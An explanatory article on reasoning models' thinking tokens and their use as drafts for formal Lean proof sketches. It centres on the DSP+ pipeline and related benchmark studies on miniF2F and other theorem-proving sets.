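# Thinking Tokens in Mathematical Reasoning and Their Use in Proof Sketches

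## Reasoning models, thinking tokens and proof sketches

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes a long stretch of working before it gives its answer. Early examples are OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) attributes these models' large gains in Olympiad-level mathematics and in programming to this working. According to *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025), models usually learn to do this through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when a checker confirms its answer, or through fine-tuning on working that another reasoning model has produced.

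The thinking tokens a model produces while working on a mathematics problem often contain the idea of a proof. A formal prover (a program that searches for proofs a computer can check) could also use that idea if it were put in a short, orderly form. Researchers have tried to extract such proof sketches and to find out how much the thinking tokens help the model get the mathematics right.

### The thinking block and the final response

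Language models write in tokens, pieces of text that range from a single character to a whole word. A reasoning model's output has two parts. In the first, the thinking block, the model tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons dead ends. The second is the final response, which usually contains a cleaned-up solution and the answer. The tokens in the thinking block are called thinking tokens, and the text they form is the reasoning trace.

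The programmer Ronacher (2026) explains in *What Is Reasoning* that a trace is ordinary text, set apart from the answer only by the special marker tokens around it. The software that runs the model uses these markers to separate the two. SGLang's *Reasoning Parser*, a component of an open-source program for running language models, puts the trace in one field of the reply and the final response in another, and vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs* describes the same arrangement in a comparable program. The markers differ between model families, so the software has to use the right ones for the model it is running. The original DeepSeek-R1 starts its trace without an opening marker, so only the closing marker separates the trace from the answer.

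Deleting a trace only requires finding the closing marker and dropping everything before it, but the remaining text can still contain reasoning. In one of SGLang's examples, a small model derived from R1 is asked "What is 1+3?" Its thinking block takes three sentences to identify the operation, carry it out and arrive at 4. The final response then repeats the addition in three numbered steps. On a hard problem, the final response may be a full written solution. An experiment that empties or disables the thinking block therefore tests only the effect of that block, not of written reasoning in general, because the model can still reason afterwards.

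Outsiders can read the full trace of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, but the large commercial providers do not show full traces. OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning tokens and offers an optional summary, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar system of "thought summaries". According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude users get either an empty block or a summary written by a different model from the one that did the thinking. All three companies still charge for the full thinking. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its thinking in full, while the later Claude 4 models returned a summary.

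The main worry is distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's output. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* gives this as the reason for encrypting the thinking. Users receive the encrypted copy and can send it back so the model can continue from where it stopped, but they cannot use it elsewhere. OpenAI drops the stored reasoning when a conversation moves to another model family. Anthropic returns an error on its newest models if anything before the thinking block has changed, unless the developer has chosen to have the block removed instead.

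This makes a trace hard to reuse, because reuse normally means giving the text to a different program, such as a second model that translates it into a formal language. A closed model provides only the final response and perhaps a summary. The summary might serve as a plan, since Anthropic designs its summaries to keep the key ideas, but it is poor evidence of what the trace contained. A request to repeat the reasoning in the final response may be refused. Experiments that cut, edit or replace the thinking therefore depend heavily on open-weight models. Ma and colleagues, who worked with one of these, write that they lacked the access to intervene in closed models. How far such results apply to the strongest commercial systems is partly a guess.

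### Two meanings of "thinking tokens"

The literature uses "thinking tokens" in two incompatible ways. In the broad sense, they are all the tokens in the thinking block. Google uses the term in this sense when it lets developers set a budget of thinking tokens. *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) does too. Its system, DSP+, discards the thinking tokens and builds a formal proof from the short plan that follows them.

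In the narrow sense, thinking tokens are particular words. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how informative a model's internal state was about the correct answer at each step of its output, and gave the name to words that tended to appear where this measure jumped, such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "Therefore". *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for "wait", "hmm", "however" and a few others. In January 2026, *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) still used it this way, for the words that open a step of reasoning, and found that more than 90% of the steps that began with "Wait" were reflection on earlier work.

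*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) keeps the model's thinking block, despite its title, and only stops the model from writing words on a list that includes "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm". Thinking tokens in this narrow sense are also fewer than the reasoning tokens that make up the whole block. Ding and colleagues counted an average of 106 of their thinking tokens per response from a small reasoning model, whereas OpenAI puts reasoning tokens at anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands per response.

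From here on, the term has only its broad sense. Reflection words are words that signal checking or a change of approach, such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively".

### A right answer, a written proof and a Lean proof

Suppose a model is asked for the remainder when the sum of two even integers is divided by 2. It might write that 2 + 4 = 6, that 6 is even, and that the remainder is therefore 0. The answer is right, but the argument covers only one pair of numbers and does not show that the remainder is 0 for every pair. Final-answer accuracy, the usual measure on mathematical benchmarks, is the share of problems with a correct final answer, so this response would still receive full marks.

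Real models make the same kind of mistake in less obvious forms. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work by Lewkowycz and colleagues in which models reached the right answer through an incorrect proof, more often as the problems got harder. Such errors are hard to catch unless a person reads the proof.

A rigorous written proof has to cover every case. The proof that the sum of two even integers is even is short. If *a* and *b* are even, then *a* = 2*r* and *b* = 2*s* for some integers *r* and *s*, so *a* + *b* = 2(*r* + *s*), which leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2. Somebody still has to judge whether each step follows, which is easy for one line of algebra but much harder for five pages, where a reader can miss one bad step among many good ones.

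With a Lean proof, a computer makes this judgment. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. Its textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, explains that systems of this type require every inference and every step of a calculation to be justified by earlier definitions and theorems, all the way down to the axioms. Once Lean accepts a complete proof, nobody needs to reread the argument. People still need to read the theorem, because Lean can't check whether its formal statement matches the intended problem.

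Mathematicians leave out steps they regard as trivial, but a Lean proof must include them all. Jiang and colleagues saw this as the reason written proofs are hard to translate directly into formal ones, and they added an intermediate stage.

### Proof sketches

That stage is the proof sketch, a formal outline that states the intermediate claims of a proof and leaves their proofs to be filled in. For the sum of two even numbers, a sketch in Lean could look like this:

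```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : Int)
    (ha : ∃ r : Int, a = 2 * r) (hb : ∃ s : Int, b = 2 * s) :
    ∃ t : Int, a + b = 2 * t := by
  obtain ⟨r, hr⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hb
  have h1 : a + b = 2 * r + 2 * s := by sorry
  have h2 : 2 * r + 2 * s = 2 * (r + s) := by sorry
  exact ⟨r + s, h1.trans h2⟩
```

The first three lines state the theorem that if *a* and *b* are each twice some integer, then so is *a* + *b*. The two `obtain` lines name the integers *r* and *s*. Each `have` line states an intermediate claim, with the word `sorry` where its proof should go. The last line chains the two claims and supplies *r* + *s* as the integer the theorem requires.

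The Lean community's *Mathlib Manual* describes `sorry` as a temporary placeholder, and Lean issues a warning whenever a proof contains one. The warning matters because, according to Lean's reference documentation, the axiom behind `sorry` can prove anything. Lean would also have accepted the second claim if it had read 2*r* + 2*s* = 7. In a sketch, Lean checks that each line is well formed and that the conclusion follows from the claims, but it cannot confirm that the claims are true until each `sorry` is replaced with a proof. In this example, the proof is complete once `rw [hr, hs]`, which substitutes the two known equations, replaces the first `sorry` and `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic on integers, replaces the second.

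An automated prover would hardly need help with a theorem this small. On a harder one, a good sketch replaces one large search with several small ones. Jiang and colleagues, working in another proof assistant, Isabelle, illustrate this with the inequality 10*a* ≤ 28*a*² + 1. Their sketch first moves everything to one side, then reaches the result through five intermediate claims, starting from the square of *a* − 5/28. A sketch can fail because a claim is false, or because it is true but about as hard to prove as the original theorem.

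Sketches in this style usually begin as a draft, a short proof plan in natural language. A language model then rewrites the draft in the formal language, a step called autoformalization. A draft for the example might read: "Write *a* = 2*r* and *b* = 2*s*, add, and take out the factor 2." A reasoning trace for the same theorem could well contain that sentence along with a test on 2 and 4, a question about negative numbers and a failed attempt at induction, so somebody has to decide what to keep. The draft need not be flawless. Jiang and colleagues observe that it only has to be useful for producing a good sketch, since the proof assistant checks the final result.

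### Pass@k and three benchmarks

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next. Researchers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. To estimate it for a problem, they sample *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *m*. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of *k* attempts that contain no correct one. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

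If 2 of 10 attempts are correct and *k* = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five attempts, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them miss both correct ones. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. Pass@1 for the same attempts is 0.2, which is the accuracy.

The gap between 0.2 and 0.78 is useful only if there is a way to tell which attempt succeeded. Lean can check each attempt, so a prover with a high pass@k does deliver proofs. For a problem with a numerical answer and no answer key, five attempts may just yield five different numbers. Accordingly, Ma and colleagues describe pass@32 as standard in formal theorem proving and pass@1 as the most common choice for mathematical answers and code. Equal values of *k* can also involve different amounts of computation, since an attempt may be one response from one model or, with DSP+, a run through an entire pipeline.

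Three benchmarks of formal theorem proving come up repeatedly:

- miniF2F has 488 problems at the level of high-school competitions, including some from the International Mathematical Olympiad, in two halves of 244 for validation and testing. Jiang and colleagues published fixes for numerous errors in it.
- ProofNet has 371 undergraduate problems in analysis, algebra and topology, 186 of them for testing.
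- PutnamBench draws on the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates from 1962 to 2023; Cao and colleagues used the 644 problems that then had a Lean version.

Experiments with these and with final-answer benchmarks bear on three questions. Can a long, untidy reasoning trace be turned into a sketch that a prover can complete? How much more accurate is a model with its full thinking than the same model with its thinking missing, shortened or altered? If reasoning models are better at finding the right answer, are they also better at writing a complete and rigorous proof?

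## DSP+: a pipeline that discards the thinking and keeps the draft

DSP+ builds on Draft, Sketch, and Prove (DSP), a three-stage method that Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2022, before reasoning models existed. To fill the gaps in the sketches, they used an automated prover that first tried eleven simple tactics and then Sledgehammer, Isabelle's main automation tool.

On the 244 test problems of miniF2F, this prover solved 20.9% by itself. It solved 39.3% with sketches based on human-written drafts, and 38.9%, one problem fewer, with sketches based on drafts from the largest version of Minerva, a Google language model trained on mathematical text. When Jiang and colleagues left out the draft and had a language model write the sketch straight from the problem, the prover solved 34.0%. Most of the improvement over the prover alone therefore came from having a sketch, and about five percentage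 points came from basing the sketch on a draft.

DSP did worse in Lean. Cao and colleagues cite two reimplementations that proved at most 28% and 31% of miniF2F, although one of them used OpenAI's o1. They attribute this to Aesop, Lean's general search tool, which is weaker than Sledgehammer. They released their own version, DSP+, in June 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that year. It keeps the three stages but uses a reasoning model to write the draft and a language model to help Aesop search.

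### The three stages

DSP+ combines existing models without training them further. In the default setup, QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, writes the draft. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, writes the sketch. BFS-Prover, a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in Lean proofs, works with Aesop to fill the gaps.

DSP+ gives QwQ the theorem as a formal Lean statement and prompts it to follow its thinking with a very detailed calculation that has one equation per step and no explanations. QwQ writes a thinking block and then the steps. DSP+ deletes the thinking block and passes the steps on.

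QwQ writes the draft as new text while the whole thinking trace is still in its context. DSP+ does not pick out the trace's best passages or use a second model to summarize it. It deletes the trace only after QwQ has finished the draft, so the deletion does not remove any influence the thinking had on the draft.

DeepSeek-V3 now translates the draft into a series of Lean claims without proofs. Its instructions are to write as many claims as possible, each of them easy to prove, and to watch out for Lean's number types, since 1/2 is 0 if Lean treats the numbers as integers, and 1 − 2 is 0 if it treats them as natural numbers. The model writes `prove_with` and a list of the earlier facts from which the claim should follow, instead of a bare `sorry`. The list helps because both BFS-Prover and Aesop do worse when a claim comes with many irrelevant facts. The list is sometimes wrong, so DSP+ uses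 only the listed facts for part of its search and all available facts for the rest.

DeepSeek-V3 cannot run Lean while it writes, and some of its lines contain errors. DSP+ repairs these by rule, in a step Cao and colleagues call error-line masking. If the statement of a claim is faulty, DSP+ comments out that claim and every later line that depends on it. If the statement is fine but a line in its proof fails, DSP+ replaces that line and its dependents with `sorry`, which leaves the proof to the next stage. On average, masking kept 84.2% of the lines in DeepSeek-V3's sketches, and the median sketch lost none. Masking can remove a useful claim from a sketch, but it cannot make Lean's final check accept a false proof.

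In the last stage, Aesop tries to prove each open claim by searching a tree of proof states. A proof state consists of the statement still to prove and the facts available for it, and each branch is a tactic that leads from one state to the next. Aesop normally chooses tactics by fixed rules, but in DSP+ it can also take them from BFS-Prover, which predicts the next tactic from a proof state. DSP+ samples eight tactics at a time, keeps at most four different ones, and limits the tree to 64 expansions. It searches up to eight times per claim. One pass through the pipeline calls BFS-Prover about 1,500 times, and each call generates roughly eight tokens.

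The search takes place inside the sketch. Copying each claim out as a separate theorem and sending that to a prover instead can lose information about the types of the claim's variables. Cao and colleagues give an example in which the same short proof works inside the sketch but fails in the copy.

### From 17 steps to a Lean proof

The first problem of the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for all functions *f* from the integers to the integers such that

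*f*(2*a*) + 2*f*(*b*) = *f*(*f*(*a* + *b*)) for all integers *a* and *b*.

The solutions are *f*(*z*) = 0 for every *z*, and *f*(*z*) = 2*z* + *c* for some constant *c*. The Lean version in miniF2F, imo_2019_p1, already contains this answer, so the task is to prove that the equation holds exactly when *f* has one of these forms. According to Cao and colleagues, no earlier system had proved it.

QwQ's thinking on the problem was too long for them to print. The draft has 17 steps. Setting *a* = 0 in the equation gives *f*(*f*(*b*)) = *f*(0) + 2*f*(*b*), and the same with *b* + 1 in place of *b* gives *f*(*f*(*b* + 1)) = *f*(0) + 2*f*(*b* + 1). Setting *a* = 1 gives *f*(*f*(*b* + 1)) = *f*(2) + 2*f*(*b*). Since the left sides agree,

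*f*(*b* + 1) − *f*(*b*) = (*f*(2) − *f*(0)) / 2.

The right side does not depend on *b*, so *f* changes by the same amount, *m*, each time *b* increases by 1. By step 12, the draft has reached *f*(*z*) = *mz* + *c*, where *c* is *f*(0). Even in the draft, steps 3 to 5 derive a formula for *f*(2*a*) that no later step uses.

Step 13 puts *mz* + *c* into the original equation:

2*m*(*a* + *b*) + 3*c* = *m*²(*a* + *b*) + (*m* + 1)*c*.

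This must hold for all *a* and *b*, so the coefficients of *a* + *b* and the constant terms must both match. Matching the coefficients gives 2*m* = *m*², so *m* is 0 or 2. Matching the constants gives 3*c* = (*m* + 1)*c*, or (2 − *m*)*c* = 0. If *m* is 0, *c* must be 0, and if *m* is 2, *c* can be anything.

Step 15 of the draft mistakenly has 2*c* = (*m* + 1)*c*, where step 13 requires 3*c* on the left. The mistaken equation implies (1 − *m*)*c* = 0, but the step still ends with the correct result, (2 − *m*)*c* = 0. If the proof had relied on the mistaken equation, setting *m* = 2 would have given 2*c* = 3*c*, which forces *c* to be 0 and loses every solution 2*z* + *c* except 2*z*. No prover could have proved the equation if the sketch had included it as a separate claim, because it is false.

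DeepSeek-V3's sketch includes only the conclusion:

```lean
have h15 : (2 - m) * c = 0 := by
  prove_with [h13]
```

Here `h13` is the equation of step 13, which the sketch gives in unsimplified form. The prover substituted *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and then *a* = 0, *b* = 2 into `h13` and left the rest to a tactic for linear arithmetic. Doubling the first result and subtracting the second gives 3*c* = *mc* + *c*, the equation that step 15 should have contained.

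Such errors were also common in the original DSP. Jiang and colleagues examined 50 Minerva drafts that had led to successful formal proofs and found that 21 were wrong. Sixteen had an identifiable bad step, and five only restated the conclusion. For 13 of the 21, the sketch used little of the draft and the prover succeeded without it. For the other eight, the translating model skipped or corrected the bad steps.

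The later stages also supplied parts of the 2019 proof that are missing from the draft. Step 12 goes from constant increments to a formula for *f* in one line, and the search found the necessary induction over the integers. Integer division in Lean drops the remainder, so the claim with (*f*(2) − *f*(0))/2 depends on *f*(2) − *f*(0) being even. It is even because the preceding claim makes it equal to 2*f*(*b* + 1) − 2*f*(*b*), and the `omega` tactic handled this step. The sketch's one-line proof of step 2 failed, so error-line masking replaced it with `sorry`, and the search found a different proof.

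The largest omission is a proof that functions of the two forms satisfy the equation. The draft shows only that any solution must have one of these forms, but the formal statement requires both directions. DeepSeek-V3 added the missing proof on its own, with mistakes. Masking removed the faulty part, and the prover completed the proof.

### A draft without the main idea

Cao and colleagues print a draft that failed for another Olympiad problem, imo_1977_p6. The task is to prove that *f*(*n*) = *n* for every positive integer *n*, given that *f* maps positive integers to positive integers and *f*(*n* + 1) > *f*(*f*(*n*)) for every *n*.

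QwQ's draft is an induction in 13 steps. It opens with *f*(1) = 1 and gives no reason. In the induction step, it supposes that *f*(*n* + 1) = *n* + 1 + *k* with *k* at least 1, and correctly derives *f*(*n* + 1 + *k*) < *f*(*n* + 2) from the given inequality. To get a contradiction, it then asserts without proof that *f*(*n* + 1 + *k*) ≥ *f*(*n* + 2). This would follow if *f* never decreased, but the draft doesn't show that.

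Both unsupported claims are true, since the theorem implies them, but proving them is most of the proof. The usual solution first shows by induction on *k* that *f*(*m*) ≥ *k* whenever *m* ≥ *k*. Setting *m* = *k* = *f*(*n*) then gives *f*(*f*(*n*)) ≥ *f*(*n*), hence *f*(*n* + 1) > *f*(*n*), and the rest is short. The draft includes none of this argument, so a prover would have to find it while trying to prove *f*(1) = 1.

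Cao and colleagues explain the failure by saying that the sketch and proving stages faithfully translate and execute whatever the draft contains. Their success on the 2019 problem suggests these stages can do somewhat more, since they got past a wrong coefficient, supplied an induction and added the missing half of the theorem. But because they work claim by claim, they can fix a step only if the surrounding claims are sound, and they have little chance if the plan lacks the idea that makes the problem tractable.

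A sound draft can also fail if its steps are hard to formalize. The standard solution to one multiple-choice problem is to read the answer off the graphs of two functions, which is hard to express in Lean. Other claims look trivial but are awkward to prove formally, such as a list of the divisors of 81, or the step from *a* + √*b* = 7 + √11, with *a* and *b* integers, to *a* = 7 and *b* = 11.

Sometimes the formal statement of the theorem was wrong. One miniF2F problem gives the condition log₂(log₁₆ *n*) = log₄(log₄ *n*) and asks for a proof that the digits of *n* add up to 13, which is true of the intended solution, 256. But Lean defines the logarithm of 0 as 0, so *n* = 1 also meets the condition, and its only digit is 1. DSP+ produced a sketch with twelve claims and could not prove two of them. Both concerned logarithms that can take values under Lean's convention that a human reader would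 rule out. Cao and colleagues found eight wrongly formalized problems in the test set by examining unproved claims like these. When a search without a sketch fails, there are no unproved claims to help locate the error.

### Scores and token counts

DSP+ solved 52.5% of the miniF2F test set with one pass per problem, 74.2% with 128, and 79.5% (194 of 244 problems) with 1,024. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the drafts instead of QwQ, DSP+ solved 197 problems (80.7%) with 1,024 passes. On harder benchmarks, the default setup with 128 passes solved 32.8% of ProofNet's test problems and 24 of the 644 in PutnamBench.

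These were strong results at the time for a system that Cao and colleagues assembled without training any models. Kimina-Prover Preview, a 72-billion-parameter model trained for Lean with reinforcement learning, also scored 80.7% on miniF2F and needed 8,192 attempts. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 was already ahead, with 82.4% in 32 attempts and 88.9% in 8,192. By 2026 the best provers solved nearly all of miniF2F, so it is no longer much use for telling which of them is strongest, but it is still useful for comparing variants of one pipeline.

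The problems in miniF2F come from public competitions and a public dataset, so a model may have seen their solutions in training. On ProverBench, a newer set where this was less likely, DSP+ solved 52.9% in 128 passes and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 56.5% in 128 attempts. DSP+'s competitive results therefore don't seem to come from memorized solutions.

Cao and colleagues also counted the tokens that different models used for a draft. The comparison includes two models without a thinking block, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The last column gives the share of the output that DSP+ discards.

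| Draft model | Thinking tokens | Draft tokens | Share discarded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| QwQ-32B | 5,682 | 575 | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2,888 | 693 | 81% |
| GPT-4o | none | 748 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | none | 948 | 0% |

For a problem that uses all 1,024 passes, QwQ writes about 5.8 million thinking tokens, all of which DSP+ discards. BFS-Prover still produces the most tokens, about 12,000 per pass, compared with about 6,300 for QwQ's thinking and draft together and 800 for the sketch. With R1 as the draft model, DSP+ uses about 17 million tokens in total over 1,024 passes. Kimina-Prover got the same score using about 82 million tokens over 8,192 attempts. Token counts are only a rough measure of compute, though, because a 7-billion-parameter model uses much less compute per token than a model ten times the size.

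The two reasoning models wrote the shorter drafts, which Cao and colleagues take as evidence that thinking makes a draft more concise. This is plausible because a model without a thinking block has to work the problem out in the draft itself. But the four models also differ in how they follow instructions. QwQ kept closely to the requested format, while R1 often departed from it and sometimes appended its own, usually incorrect, Lean proof, which would have lengthened its drafts.

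### What a draft is worth

Drafts from the reasoning models also led to more proofs, with R1 first and QwQ second, ahead of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Size cannot explain QwQ's lead over DeepSeek-V3, which has about twenty times as many parameters, but training might. QwQ was trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and it could be better at mathematics even with its thinking switched off. Cao and colleagues did not compare drafts written by the same model with and without thinking, which would be needed to separate the effect of thinking from that of training.

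They ran DSP+ without a draft, so that DeepSeek-V3 wrote the sketch directly from the theorem. They compared the problems solved by this and several other variants with the 194 that the default setup solved in 1,024 passes. In 128 passes, the run without a draft solved one problem that the default had missed and failed to solve 20 of the 194, so it solved 194 + 1 − 20 = 175 in total. The default setup, which includes a draft, solved 181 in 128 passes.

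Applying the same arithmetic to the percentages that Cao and colleagues report gives totals for two more variants, the default setup and the run without BFS-Prover.

| Setup, 128 passes each | Problems solved, of 244 |
|---|---:|
| R1 drafts, QwQ sketches | 186 |
| QwQ drafts in free format | 184 |
| Default: QwQ drafts in concise format | 181 |
| No draft | 175 |
| Default, with common tactics instead of BFS-Prover | 116 |

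Leaving out the draft loses six problems, or two and a half percentage points. Because sampling is random, a second run might have shown a difference of three problems or nine. Cao and colleagues attribute the small loss to DeepSeek-V3, which can produce a good sketch in one step. The 2022 results support this explanation, since leaving out the draft then lost 13 of 96 problems, with a much weaker model writing the sketches.

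The draft looks more valuable when judged by the effort it saves. With drafts, DSP+ solved 174 problems in 32 passes, about as many as it solved without them in 128, so a draft seems to save three passes out of four. Each pass with a draft uses about 50% more tokens, assuming that the sketch and the search use the same number either way. Drafts might also matter more on harder problems. Cao and colleagues ran this test only on miniF2F, where many theorems need little planning.

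A draft can also make a problem harder to solve. The one new problem that DSP+ solved without a draft had gone unsolved with QwQ's drafts, with R1's drafts, and with QwQ writing both draft and sketch, in 1,024 passes each. This may have been luck, but a bad plan does commit the sketch to a bad route, as it did with imo_1977_p6.

BFS-Prover made a far larger difference. Without it, Aesop had only a list of common tactics to choose from, and DSP+ solved 65 fewer problems. A pipeline with a draft and a sketch but no BFS-Prover did worse than DeepSeek-V3 writing complete Lean proofs by itself. Breaking a theorem into smaller claims helps only if something can prove those claims. Cao and colleagues trained nothing themselves, but they relied on a prover that others had trained.

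DSP+ did slightly better without the instruction to be concise. With free formatting, it solved three more problems in 128 passes, and the drafts were about as long. For a problem about the remainder of 29¹³ − 5¹³ on division by 7, the concise draft includes the bare equation 5⁶ mod 7 = 1. The free version adds that 7 is prime and does not divide 5, so the equation follows from Fermat's little theorem. A prover that has to justify the equation in Lean needs a theorem of this kind, so such explanations can be worth keeping. Three problems is too small a difference to show that free formatting is better, but it doesn't support making drafts as bare as possible.

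### Human proofs as drafts

In 2022, careful human proofs were barely better as drafts than those written by a good model. After 100 sketches per problem, human proofs and the largest Minerva model's drafts were one problem apart on the miniF2F test set. When Jiang and colleagues doubled the number of sketches and counted over all 488 miniF2F problems, Minerva's drafts led to 209 proofs and the human ones to 203.

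For each problem, the translating model had 100 different Minerva drafts to sketch but only one human proof, which it had to sketch repeatedly. This variety helped, since for a fixed number of sketches, Jiang and colleagues got the most proofs by sketching as many different drafts as possible. They also suspect that human proofs leave gaps too wide for an automated prover to fill. A 1959 Olympiad problem, which asks for a proof that a certain fraction is always in lowest terms, was proved using a Minerva draft but not using the human proof.

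Cao and colleagues repeated the test with reasoning models. They gave human proofs to the draft stage in one experiment and to the sketch stage in another, but DSP+ did somewhat better overall without them.

The DSP+ paper doesn't explain this result in detail, but there are several possible reasons. Solutions to competition problems are written for readers who can fill in a step or look at a graph, while QwQ was prompted to write out every calculation. The human proofs came largely from public sources, so a 2025 model may already have learned from many of them. miniF2F is also easy enough that QwQ can find proofs of most problems without help. The result applies to competition problems. In research mathematics, where a model might never find the argument alone, a human proof could still help.

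### The comparison that DSP+ leaves open

Cao and colleagues keep the sketch model's input short because language models tend to overlook information in the middle of a long text, and too much material could overload the sketch stage. If QwQ's thinking were left in, DeepSeek-V3 would receive about 6,300 tokens on average instead of 575. Much of the extra text would be failed attempts, and DeepSeek-V3 might translate one of them into Lean.

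They report no run that tests this. Their experiments remove the draft, the format instruction, the lists of facts, error-line masking and BFS-Prover, but none of them gives the sketch model the unfiltered thinking. The 79.5% therefore shows that a pipeline can do well after deleting the trace, but not whether the deletion helps or by how much. An input of 6,300 tokens is not long for a model like DeepSeek-V3, and the trace might contain justifications that the draft leaves out, such as the appeal to Fermat's theorem that the concise format suppressed.

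One of the printed drafts is an example of how DeepSeek-V3 handles leftover exploration. The theorem is the inequality ((*a* + *b*)/2)ⁿ ≤ (*a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ)/2 for positive *a* and *b*. QwQ proves it in five steps with Jensen's inequality, a general fact about convex functions, then adds a sixth step that proposes induction as an alternative. One would expect such a remark in the thinking block, but this one is in the draft, so deleting the block did not remove it. DeepSeek-V3 ignored the suggestion and based its sketch on the Jensen argument, and the prover completed the sketch. A full trace would contain many such alternatives, often without a finished proof beside them.

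## Giving formal provers an informal argument

DSP+ did somewhat worse with human proofs than without them, so a written argument does not automatically help a formal prover. The right remedy depends on why the argument didn't help. If the argument is wrong, the draft needs better mathematics. If it is right but leaves out things that Lean needs, the draft needs more detail. If the prover never learned to use such text, because it trained mainly on formal statements and Lean code, the remedy is another prover.

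### Own reasoning, a supplied solution or neither

*FormalMATH* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested three prompts on two versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which writes a complete Lean proof in one pass. One version was only fine-tuned, and the other was also trained with reinforcement learning. The first prompt asked only for Lean. The second also asked the prover to write its reasoning in natural language between the lines of Lean, and the third added a written solution to the second. The test set had 425 problems, mostly from high-school competitions, and the provers made up to 3,200 attempts at each.

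| Version of the prover | Lean only | Supplied solution | Own reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuned | 47.0% | 49.2% | 50.6% |
| With reinforcement learning | 49.8% | 51.2% | 51.7% |

Yu and colleagues describe this as an inverse relationship between guidance and success, but their results support a weaker claim. The prover solved more problems with a supplied solution than with none, and only slightly fewer than with its own reasoning (about six fewer for one version and two for the other). *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) reports a similar gain from a prover's own reasoning over plain Lean, with its largest prover solving more Putnam problems with reasoning switched on than off.

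These were the only provers in the study that had trained with all three kinds of prompt, so a lack of suitable training can't explain why the supplied solutions did not help more. Yet the solutions made the fine-tuned version's predictions less certain. Its average perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, rose from 1.93 to 5.07.

Yu and colleagues suspect that written solutions leave out the parameters and case distinctions that Lean's tactics require. Their example is the theorem that no integers *x* and *y* satisfy *x*³ + *y*⁴ = 7. The supplied solution uses remainders on division by 7. Its claims are that *x*³ can leave only 0, 1 or 6, that *y*⁴ can leave only 0, 1 or 2, and that no two of these add up to a multiple of 7. The prover followed this plan, but its final tactic failed to find a contradiction. According to Yu and colleagues,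 the proof needed to spell out each case.

But the solution itself is wrong, so more detail could not have fixed the proof. Division by 7 cannot rule out a solution, because the remainders 6 and 1 add up to 7, and 0 and 0 add up to 0. With *x* = 6 and *y* = 1, *x*³ + *y*⁴ is 217, which is 31 × 7. The list of remainders for *y*⁴ also omits 4, the remainder of 3⁴ = 81.

When the prover generated its own reasoning, it took remainders modulo 13 instead of 7. Cubes then leave 0, 1, 5, 8 or 12, and fourth powers leave 0, 1, 3 or 9. No cube remainder and fourth-power remainder add to 7 or 20, so the sum never leaves a remainder of 7, and Lean accepted the proof. The example, meant to illustrate missing detail, is therefore better evidence that a wrong argument does harm. A single case is little evidence of how many of the supplied solutions were wrong.

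*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) provides firmer evidence of this kind. It introduces Gobble-Prover, which was trained on problems that came with a list of possible answers. Correct candidates raised the share of its proofs that Lean accepted, and wrong ones lowered it, so training a prover to read extra input does not protect it from bad input. The number of wrong candidates hardly mattered as long as the right one was on the list, with pass rates of 35.4%, 34.8% and 34.9% for lists of 6, 8 and 12. A reasoning trace also tends to mix wrong ideas with a right one, but a short list of answers is much easier to sort through than thousands of tokens of argument.

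### Correct hints that hurt some provers

Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026), in *MathAdv*, gave models hints that were correct by design. Their benchmark covers 13 areas of undergraduate and graduate mathematics. For most problems, experts also wrote a multiple-choice question about which theorem or strategy would be most useful. For example, one problem asks for the expected time until a biased random walk reaches one of two barriers, and the correct choice is the optional stopping theorem. The prompt for the Lean proof then included a hint based on the multiple-choice question and its correct answer.

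The hints helped the general-purpose models DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 but substantially lowered the scores of two versions of Goedel-Prover, a specialized Lean prover. The table gives each model's scores without hints. The direct-answer questions ask for a number or expression and don't require Lean.

| Model | Lean proofs | Direct answers | Multiple choice | Effect of hints on Lean proofs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
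| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.31% | 66.7% | 75.00% | higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.94% | 58.0% | 51.71% | higher |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 10.62% | 4.9% | 21.23% | much lower |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO | 11.25% | 4.9% | 19.52% | much lower |

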